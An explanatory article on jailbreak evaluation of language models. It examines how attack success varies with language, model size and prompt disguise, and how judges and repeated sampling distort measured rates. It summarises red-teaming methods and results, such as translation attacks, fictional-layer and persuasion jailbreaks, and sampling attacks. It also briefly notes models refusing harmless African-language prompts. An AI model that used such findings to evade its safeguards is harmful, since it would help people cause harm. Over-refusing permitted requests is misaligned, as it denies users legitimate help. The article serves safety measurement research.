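# Reversed risk gradients in AI safety testing: language, model size and prompt obfuscation

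## What a risk gradient is and why three of them seem obvious

A risk gradient is an expectation that vulnerability to misuse will rise or fall as one variable changes. Three are common in the safety testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first is that models are easier to misuse in languages with little training text. The second is that small models are easier to misuse than large ones. The third is that a disguised request gets past a model's safeguards more often than the same request in plain words. Researchers have confirmed each expectation in some settings and found that it fails in others.

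A jailbreak, a prompt built to break down a model's resistance, can reverse which of two languages is riskier. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 200 harmful requests from a standard test set published in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Asked plainly, the model gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of the requests in English and 50.0% in Telugu, a south Indian language with far less text online. Under one jailbreak, the figures were 94.5% in English and 60.0% in Telugu. The study covered ten languages and six models, not all of which showed this reversal.

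### Terms

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and later training teaches it to follow instructions. In a further stage, called safety training, developers adjust the model so that it refuses requests for things like malware or weapons instructions, often using human or automated ratings of its answers.

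A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system to find its failures, on behalf of its owner or the public. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe an early exercise at the AI company Anthropic, in which they asked 324 crowdworkers to make a chat assistant behave badly. Much red teaming is now automated.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by sending a modified prompt P′ instead. Sending P unchanged is a plain request. Obfuscation is one way to modify P. It changes how the request is written, for example by encoding it or rewriting its style, but keeps the intent. Other jailbreaks leave the request legible and surround it with instructions or a fictional role.

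Testers usually report the attack success rate, or ASR. For N test inputs x₁ to x_N, all meant to draw out some harmful behaviour y, Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response and c is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Everything in the formula rests on it. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that 66 of 76 red-teaming papers report ASR, and that two judges scoring identical responses could disagree about which of two models was the more vulnerable. In the Telugu case the judge was GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, which sorted responses into safe, unsafe and invalid. Only the unsafe ones count towards the percentages, so an incoherent reply in Telugu looks the same as a refusal.

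A language's resource level is the amount of training text that exists in it. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and the rest are low-resource. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses a different scheme, which moves Bengali from low to medium and Arabic from medium to high.

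Model size usually means parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts. The "8B" in Llama-3.1-8B stands for eight billion parameters. But Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters and uses only about 13 billion for each piece of text it processes, as Pal notes in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), so whether it is large or mid-sized depends on which number the tester uses.

### What a test can show

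Suppose a tester expects larger models to be less vulnerable and measures ASR at several sizes. If ASR falls as size increases, the result is as expected. If ASR does not change with size, the result is flat. If it rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, the result is non-monotonic. The result is reversed only if ASR rises with size, meaning that larger models are more vulnerable. Published studies of model size have found all four patterns.

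Pal's own results confirm this. Pal put 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate under jailbreak fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. Three Llama models followed the same pattern. The models also differed in how they were run, since Pal ran the smaller ones locally in compressed form and reached the larger ones through hosted services.

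Across six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, though the families differed a good deal from one another. A flat result like this is easy to confuse with a lack of data. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR, with a p-value of 0.12. If size made no difference, a correlation that strong would still turn up in about one such comparison in eight. The correlation suggests a tendency in the expected direction, and the fact that seven models are too few to establish it is not evidence that size doesn't matter.

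Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models in *JailBound* and found that mid-sized Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma models were more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger models in their families. Pal cites an earlier reversal among models trained on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek, where one automated attack succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. These studies used different attacks, judges and models, so their findings can all be right.

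No single one of the four labels fits the Telugu case. The language gradient holds by 44 points on plain requests but reverses by 34.5 points under the jailbreak. An ordering that holds under one condition and reverses under another is a crossing, which statisticians call a qualitative interaction. A tester with correct numbers would have reported a confirmation after running only plain requests, or a reversal after running only the jailbreak.

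A second factor can flatten a risk gradient without reversing it. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 4.34% of plain requests in high-resource languages, 11.32% in medium-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource languages. When they added a jailbreak instruction, the rates rose at every resource level and the differences between levels largely disappeared, but the gradient did not reverse.

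### Why the expectations seem obvious

The argument that models are less safe outside English starts from the fact that most safety research is on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics venues. For 2024, they counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 on all other languages and combinations. Of 24 leading models with published system reports, they found that 20 supported many languages, but only five of the makers reported multilingual safety training and red teaming. These are counts of papers and reports, and the mix of languages in the training data could differ. Still, they fit Deng and colleagues' account, in which a model learns many languages during pretraining and then gets safety training mostly in English. Protection should then weaken as one moves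 away from English. Early tests on plain requests supported this. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of 520 harmful requests in English and with 53% of the same requests in Zulu.

The expectation that larger models are harder to attack goes back at least to Ganguli and colleagues, who compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Of the four types they tested, only models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew. The other three, including a plain language model without any safety measure, showed no trend.

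Two arguments are usually given for expecting larger models to be safer. The first is that large models get more data and more careful safety work, while small ones, according to *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), have trouble balancing ability against security within a limited scale. This argument depends partly on what developers do rather than on size itself, so it would stop applying if a developer put serious safety work into a small model. The second is that larger models are more capable and so should be better at recognising harmful requests, but that capability also makes them better at following a complicated attack.

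Disguised prompts seem riskier because safety training can cover only some of the ways to phrase a request. A model that has learned to refuse a request in ordinary prose may never have been trained on the same request in an unusual form.

The theory behind much of this comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways in which safety training fails. Mismatched generalization occurs when pretraining covered a kind of input but safety training did not, so the model can do the task but has not learned to refuse it. Competing objectives occur when an attacker creates a conflict between the model's training to be safe and its training to continue text and follow instructions. For example, a prompt might include instructions that are harmless in themselves but leave little room for a refusal.

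Mismatched generalization covers both language and disguise. Yong, Menghini and Bach describe the weakness they found in low-resource languages as a case of it, and Wei and colleagues list translation as a form of obfuscation. The definition requires both that safety training missed the input and that the model can understand and answer it. The everyday version of the argument tends to leave out the second condition. If a language is so rare or a disguise so heavy that the model cannot understand the prompt, the theory predicts that the attack will fail, and the gradient should flatten or reverse.

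If an attack exploits competing objectives by relying on a model's readiness to follow instructions, it may well work best where the model follows instructions best, which for most models means in English. There is no particular reason for it to work best where the model has had the least safety training.

Neither idea gives much support to the expectation about size. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix either failure. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, so a larger model trained the same way has the same conflict. Mismatched generalization could even get worse, because larger models gain new abilities that safety training must then be extended to cover.

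The theory is still used, though more as a working hypothesis than as an established mechanism. Wei and colleagues worked with proprietary models and could confirm it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the same two failures and tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

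### What a wrong ordering costs

Red teams cannot test everything, so they use an assumed gradient to decide what to leave out. Yong, Menghini and Bach warned in 2023 that testing only in English may give a false sense of security. A team that accepts the language gradient might make the opposite mistake: it could run its jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B only in Telugu, get a rate of 60.0%, and take that for the worst case. The rate in English was above 90%.

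The same goes for the choice between plain requests and jailbreaks. In Pal's study, plain requests ranked the twelve models almost exactly as jailbreaks did, with a rank correlation of 0.96, although they badly understated the level of risk. Someone who only wanted to know which model was safer could have skipped the jailbreaks. But using only plain requests to compare English and Telugu on Llama-3.1-8B gives the wrong answer about which language is safer. Plain requests can also be the harder test. Yi and colleagues found that two small models, TinyLlama and MobiLlama, did poorly on plain requests but resisted jailbreaks noticeably better.

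People also use test results to decide which models to trust. Pal measured an ASR under jailbreak of 41.0% for Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, and 25.4% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion. A team choosing by size would prefer Mixtral, the model that failed more often. The robustness of small models matters to anybody who puts models on phones or in cars, where larger ones don't fit and there is little room for additional filters. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models of at most 5 billion parameters and found that 37.3% of them gave harmful answers to more than half of the plain requests. A few families, such as Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3, were comparatively robust. The paper also found that the details of a model's training had more to do with its robustness than its size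 did, contrary to what it calls common intuition.

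## Why an attack needs a model that understands it

For a harmful request to succeed, a model has to understand it, comply with it and produce an answer that somebody could use. Let u be the share of harmful requests that the model understands, c the share of understood requests with which it complies, and k the share of those compliant answers that are usable. The share of all requests that end in a usable harmful answer is then

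h = u × c × k

Here c is compliance, not the judge in the formula for ASR. The equation holds exactly if testers measure each share only among requests that passed the previous step. No factor can be greater than 1, so h can't be greater than the smallest factor. A model that understands 30% of requests in some language can give usable harmful answers to at most 30%, whatever its safety training.

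The usual argument for a risk gradient is that models get less safety training outside English and ordinary prose. That argument concerns only compliance, c. Understanding and usability tend to fall as compliance rises, and a tester who measures only h sees the combined effect of all three.

### Measuring the factors separately

Whether a model answers or refuses a request is an unreliable measure of understanding, because it also depends on the model's willingness to comply. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured understanding separately by asking models to summarise the goal of each harmful request in English and label its intent, without carrying it out. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested requests in unusual spellings, such as Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters). The model was shown each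 request with four possible meanings, each labelled with a letter, and the test measured the probability it gave to each letter. The model wrote no reply, so it could not refuse.

To measure compliance, testers need to exclude responses that miss the point. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to sort responses into irrelevant, harmful and harmless, where harmless meant a refusal. Its "following rate" is the share of all responses that are relevant, and its "harmful rate" is the share of the relevant responses that are harmful. These rates are close to u and c but don't match them exactly, since a model that understood a request but replied with nonsense would lower the following rate.

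Whether an answer is usable needs a second judgement, made only on answers that engage with the request. Bin Safi found that 548 of 12,000 responses were on topic and didn't refuse, but only 116 of those (21%) contained specific and usable harmful content. That figure probably underestimates k, because the 548 included harmless safety warnings as well as real attempts to help.

### When the ordering flips

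Suppose a tester moves along a gradient from condition 1 to condition 2, say from English to Swahili. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(h₂/h₁) = log(u₂/u₁) + log(c₂/c₁) + log(k₂/k₁)

For small steps, the proportional changes add up. If compliance rises by 5% while understanding falls by 2% and usability by 1%, h rises by about 2%. When the expected gradient comes from rising compliance, it reverses once understanding and usability together fall by a larger percentage than compliance rises.

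Compliance also cannot exceed 100%. A model that complies with 5% of the requests it understands in English could comply up to 20 times as often in another language, but one that already complies with 70% could do so at most 1.43 times as often. When a jailbreak works well in English, compliance therefore has little room to rise in another language, and a moderate loss of understanding is enough to reverse the order of risk between the two languages.

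The numbers in this example are invented:

| Condition | u | c | k | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, English | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| Plain request, low-resource language | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 16.8% |
| Jailbreak, English | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 59.9% |
| Jailbreak, low-resource language | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 14.0% |

The model complies more often in the low-resource language than in English on both plain and jailbroken requests, but the low-resource language is riskier only on plain ones. On plain requests, compliance is eight times as high as in English. The other two factors are lower and cut h by a little more than half, so the low-resource language is still 3.5 times as risky. Under the jailbreak, compliance is only 1.14 times as high, and the other two factors together fall to about a fifth of their English level. Even if the model complied with every jailbroken low-resource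 request it understood, h would reach only 17.5%.

The same ceiling applies to the Telugu reversal that Atil and colleagues measured. The jailbreak succeeded so often in English that compliance in Telugu could be at most about 6% higher in relative terms. Any larger loss of understanding or usability would produce a reversal. It is impossible to tell from the success rates alone whether such a loss caused this one, because lower compliance in Telugu would have the same effect.

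A gradient can also rise and then fall. Let x run from 0, for English, to 1, for a language that the model can't read at all. Suppose that understanding falls in a straight line, u = 1 − x, while compliance rises in a straight line from its English value c₀ to 1, and k stays constant. Then

h = k(1 − x)(c₀ + (1 − c₀)x)

and the peak lies at

x* = (1 − 2c₀) / (2(1 − c₀))

With c₀ = 0.05, h peaks at x = 0.47, where the model understands about half of what it reads. There h is 26% of k, up from 5% in English, and it then falls to zero. As c₀ rises, the peak moves towards English, and once c₀ reaches 0.5 the hump disappears and risk only falls as x increases. The same model could therefore show a hump on plain requests and a full reversal under a jailbreak.

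Real curves won't be straight lines. In general, the peak comes where the proportional loss of understanding equals the proportional gain in compliance, and if one is always larger than the other, there is no peak. Wang and colleagues found something like this pattern in small models. Multilingual models were relatively more vulnerable in medium-resource languages, while English-only models were generally easier to attack in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

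### Evidence that comprehension matters

The rates that Shen and colleagues report for Llama-2-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, imply such a reversal. In high-resource languages, the model followed an average of 90.8% of requests and its harmful rate averaged 35.6%, so it gave harmful answers to about 32% of all requests. In low-resource languages, the averages were 36.8% and 57.0%, which give about 21%. These totals are approximate because they multiply averages. The harmful rate was higher in low-resource languages, but the model followed so few requests that it produced less harm overall. GPT-4 understood more, so it kept the expected order, with more harm in low-resource languages. In Igbo, a Nigerian language, it followed 72% of requests and its harmful rate was 38%, or about 27% overall, while its harmful rate did not exceed 2% in any high-resource language.

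Nawal and colleagues measured whether models understood a harmful request separately from how they responded to it. Each of their 296 requests included the address of a web page that gave direct help with the harmful task. The page stayed in English while the language of the request changed. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goals of 99.2% of requests in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Once they had fetched the page, these models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in those four languages.

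An automated audit found that refusals stayed at around 25% of answers, though they should have become more common if better safety had caused that fall. Unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The probe results also link the fall to poor understanding. With copyright requests excluded, the harmful share stayed about level on requests that the models understood, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages, but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on requests they did not understand. Four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI understood these languages much better, and their harmful share rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% outside it.

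The 53.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the decomposition, since a model that doesn't understand a request should not be able to fulfil it. The models may have taken harmful material from the English page without understanding the request. Or, because the probe and the answer were separate outputs, a model might fail the probe and still understand enough to answer. The link between comprehension and harm in this study is a correlation.

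Restricting a comparison to understood requests can also skew it, because changing the language changes which requests the model understands, and those that remain may be the simpler ones. For this reason, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) uses the restriction only as a secondary check. The estimated effect of swapping the translated parts of a prompt was 5.3 percentage points for both Spanish and Chinese. Among requests that Google's Gemini could recover, it was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues labelled by hand whether models had understood each disguised request. They found that attacks succeeded more often when the model had understood the request, both in a single message and over several turns.

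### Safety through incapacity

A model with a low u can look safe without having learned to refuse anything. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this "safety-by-failure". They tested PALO, a model for images and text that acquired much of its multilingual ability late in training, from translated instructions. It gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of written harmful requests in English, Spanish, French and Chinese, but to only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. Refusals were also rare in Bengali and Urdu, where the model instead described images that weren't there, repeated filler text or went off topic.

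If a model is safe only because it can't understand an attack, that safety lasts only until it can. Malik and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data at several stages of training. It was safer overall, but the order of the languages was reversed, with 3% unsafe answers in English and 16% in Bengali, which had been one of PALO's safest languages. The two models differ in much more than their command of Bengali, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of comprehension. But it does show that a developer could learn little from PALO's 6% about the safety of a more capable successor.

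Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, found similar behaviour in models built for particular countries. They counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. Across 27 such models, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation follows from the scoring, because a reply can't count as both a successful attack and an irrelevant one. But of the seven models with success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. Ten leading international models gave almost no irrelevant or incoherent replies. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that process sound and video, also describes how models can appear safer because they don't understand a request, and recommends checking comprehension before scoring safety.

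Greater capability can also bring refusals back. The largest model in Bin Safi's study, Gemma-3-27B, refused 74% of Arabizi requests, far more than most of the smaller models. It also had the highest rate of specific harmful content in Arabizi, at 4.0%. Better understanding lets a model refuse as well as help, and c determines which it does.

### Where the decomposition breaks down

The three factors are not independent. Wang and colleagues compared small models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Higher-scoring models complied less often with plain harmful requests (correlation −0.71) but more often with one automated jailbreak (correlation 0.55). A more capable model may both understand a complicated attack better and recognise a plain harmful request more reliably, so a change in capability can raise u and lower c at once.

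The models Bin Safi tested could work out a request's meaning when asked, but often didn't use it when answering. In a multiple-choice test, Qwen3-4B identified the meaning of 78.5% of Arabizi requests, where guessing would give 25%. Yet it refused only 5% of them, against 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. Most of the lost refusals became off-topic text rather than harmful answers. When five models had to rewrite each request in its usual script and then answer their own version, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and spelling. A comprehension probe can therefore overstate the u that matters for an attack.

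*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) distinguishes a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful from one that recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse. Both models comply, so their responses alone don't show which failure occurred. In low-resource languages, harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart by measuring the models' internal activity, which suggests that the failure often comes after recognition.

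A model that doesn't understand a request may also refuse it by default. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, possibly because they reacted to unsafe-looking words and missed the meaning of the sentence. Default refusals don't change h, because the model would not have fulfilled a request it didn't understand anyway. But they distort u and c if the tester takes every refusal as a sign of understanding. If the model in the invented jailbreak example refused half of the requests it didn't understand, then in the low-resource language u would appear to be 0.68 instead of 0.35, and c 0.41 instead of 0.80. In English, c would only drop from 0.70 to 0.68. The tester would conclude that the model was more careful in the low-resource language, when it was actually less careful.

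Some reversals have little to do with comprehension. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 combinations of model and sampling settings and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These included every version of Grok, xAI's model family. An audit of Grok's responses found incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for it changed the attack success rate by less than 1%. The rate in English stayed 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in every low-resource language. Grok evidently understood the requests and complied more often in English, so the reversal lies in c, which the decomposition does not explain.

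## How scoring can create or hide a reversal

Testers measure an attack success rate because they cannot observe h, the share of requests that end in a usable harmful answer. The rate depends on h, but also on how a judge scores the responses and how many responses each request gets. Changing the scoring or the number of responses can change which of two attacks, languages or models looks more dangerous, even though the models stay the same.

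In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests. The attack that translated the requests into low-resource languages ranked first, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model scored the responses for specific and convincing help.

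### One attack under three judges

The 96.0% comes from keyword matching. A program searches each response for a fixed list of refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy for compliance, because a response can avoid the listed phrases and still give an attacker nothing useful.

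The 2.7% comes from the model Qwen3-30B, which followed the criteria of StrongREJECT, a published scoring rubric. The judge decides whether a response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (v), each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + v − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted a success when z was above 0.5, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7. The rubric also treats a response with no content relevant to the request as a refusal, which gives it a score of zero.

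The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase, but the rubric doesn't, because they give no help with the request.

Keyword matching therefore counts many comprehension failures as successful attacks. In the invented jailbreak example from the previous section, the model understood 95% of requests in English and 35% in the low-resource language, and h was 59.9% and 14.0%. Suppose the model never refused a request it didn't understand. Keyword matching would count all of those requests as successes, plus the ones it understood and complied with. The measured attack success rate would be 71.5% in English and 93.0% in the low-resource language, which would hide the reversal.

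Nguyen and colleagues' counts show a similar change. Keyword matching counted 19 of 150 plain requests in English as successful, compared with 144 of 150 translated requests. The rubric counted 12 and 4. Translated requests therefore succeeded more often, as expected, by 83 percentage points under keyword matching, but less often by 5 points under the rubric. The reversal is weak evidence about the models, since all 12 successes in English came from Vicuna, but the 83-point gradient is clearly largely an artefact of the scoring.

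Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, which was neither consistently stricter nor more lenient than the rubric judge. It gave the translation attack 62.7%, much more than the rubric did, but found no successes for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, where the rubric found 37.3%. Without human labels for the individual responses, nobody can say which judge was right about DeepInception. The rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, was not fully independent, because it was also used in building two of the attacks. One of these, a persuasion attack, had the highest average under the rubric (52.7%) but only 6.7% under the classifier.

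### How many attempts count

An ASR usually counts requests, not responses. Under best-of-K scoring, a tester collects up to K responses to each request and records a success if any of them succeeds. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the request succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each response independently has a 1% chance of a successful attack (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single response, about 60% for 90 responses and about 98% for 400. Best-of-K is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it differs from the one-shot rate.

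Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many responses each could draw per request. In the main test, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate under the rubric, and DeepInception had 32%. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception could draw one response. The researchers then allowed DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Because the rewriting attack had both fewer searches and fewer responses, the experiment can't show which change mattered. The researchers also did not repeat the complete runs to measure how much the rates vary by chance.

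If every request had the same 32% chance of success with each response, five responses would have raised DeepInception's success rate to about 85%. It reached only 66%. One likely reason is that some requests succeed almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts make little difference to either.

Differences of this kind can reverse the ranking of two languages as the number of responses per request grows, even when the judge is perfect and the budgets are equal. Suppose that in one language a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, while in another every request has a 5% chance of success each time. With one response per request, the success rates are 20% and 5%. The first language is still ahead with four responses, at 20% against 18.5%, but it falls behind with five, and with 50 the rates are 20% and 92%. Both rankings are correct, since the first language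 is riskier if an attacker tries once and the second is riskier if the attacker keeps trying.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a real effect of this sort when they varied the temperature of Llama 2 13B Chat. Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the best-of-49 rate rose because it counts a request as successful if any of 49 attempts succeeds, so even a small chance per attempt can raise it.

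### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a request from some population succeeds, under stated conditions and by a stated definition of success. They argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if the comparison has conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each ASR accurately measures its intended probability. Their analogy for an incoherent comparison is a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that no sample size would fix.

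A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for an attack that varies a model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, an attack that optimises text added to the prompt. The first attack drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the best one for the judge. GCG got one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success about 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap does not show that the first attack is more effective.

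The same mismatch can distort a comparison between plain and disguised requests. A published evaluation of 17 jailbreaks allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts but the plain requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak reached an ASR of 88%, most of the others were below 60%, and the plain requests reached 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 requests from that evaluation to the same model unchanged, 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage could therefore have come from the extra attempts.

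The 83% and 88% come from different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that the figures cannot be compared directly. They expected the two judges to mostly agree, but had no direct check. They also criticise the requests, finding that complying with only one of the ten in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. Both rates may therefore include harmless answers.

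Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2-7B. None of their 50 plain requests succeeded in the main test, which used one response per request. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. None of the eight attacks had exceeded 30% on this model under the rubric. The higher rate for plain requests does not show that they were more dangerous than jailbreaks, because no attack had been allowed more than 25 responses.

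Two studies can use the same name for different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for two different calculations. Suppose an attack has five prompt templates, and each works on a different fifth of the requests. If a request counts as a success when any template works, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100%. If the tester calculates an ASR for each template and reports the highest, the reported rate is 20%.

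The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not always reproduce published attack success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require the response to fulfil the harmful purpose.

### When the judge's errors differ

Suppose two tests use the same definition of success and the same number of attempts, so the judge's errors are the only remaining scoring problem. Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that meet the definition. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

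Real successes make up a share α of the responses, and the judge passes TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge passes FPR of those. The expected one-shot ASR, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test, is the sum:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The same equation can be written as

E(ASR) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR in two conditions, the expected difference between the measured ASRs is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. As long as TPR is greater than FPR, this shrinks the gap but keeps the order, so an inaccurate judge can reverse the order only if its error rates differ between the conditions.

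The following numbers are invented:

| Condition | α | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 22.0% |
| Low-resource language | 10% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 31.5% |

In this example, English is twice as risky as the low-resource language, which reverses the expected gradient. The tester sees the expected gradient instead, because the judge counts a quarter of the failed attacks in the low-resource language as successes. Any false positive rate above about 14% in that language would be enough to hide the reversal. If the two language labels were swapped, the same errors would make the tester see a reversal that doesn't exist.

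Error rates of roughly this size occur even in English. Mu compared six judges with human labels. On one set of 330 responses that were not refusals, the false positive rate was 3.9% for JADES, a judge that splits each request into smaller questions. A JailbreakBench benchmark judge that gives a single overall verdict classified 85.5% of the responses correctly, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Its published scores imply a false positive rate of about 12%. Both of Mu's data sets are in English, so they don't show how much the rates change in another language. Many studies don't measure this change. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that report a judge's reliability pooled over several languages, or that check it only in English.

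There is better evidence that errors vary between models and between attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. On responses to requests without a jailbreak, half of which were harmful, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall, which could distort a comparison of model sizes. The human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals, so the low accuracy applies to difficult cases rather than a whole test.

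A judge that is equally accurate in two conditions can still bias the comparison if its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. They also cite a published case in which two judges ranked two models differently. For the same jailbreak, a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

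Best-of-K scoring amplifies false positives. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed responses is 1 − (1 − FPR)^K, where FPR is the false positive rate for a single response. Nguyen and colleagues point out that with an FPR of 1% and 50 responses, this chance is 39.5%, even if no response is harmful. With an FPR of 0.1%, it would be 4.9%. A difference in FPR between languages that hardly matters for single responses could therefore produce a gap of 35 points under best-of-50. Similarly, an FPR of only 0.7% could produce the 50% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues found for plain requests with 100 responses each, even with no real successes. One author's informal reading of the responses suggested a rate of about 42%, so most of the successes were probably real, but that reading did not follow a formal definition.

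### Correcting for judge error

If a tester knows TPR and FPR, solving the equation for α gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the invented example, it gives (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20% for English and (0.315 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 10% for the low-resource language, which restores the true order.

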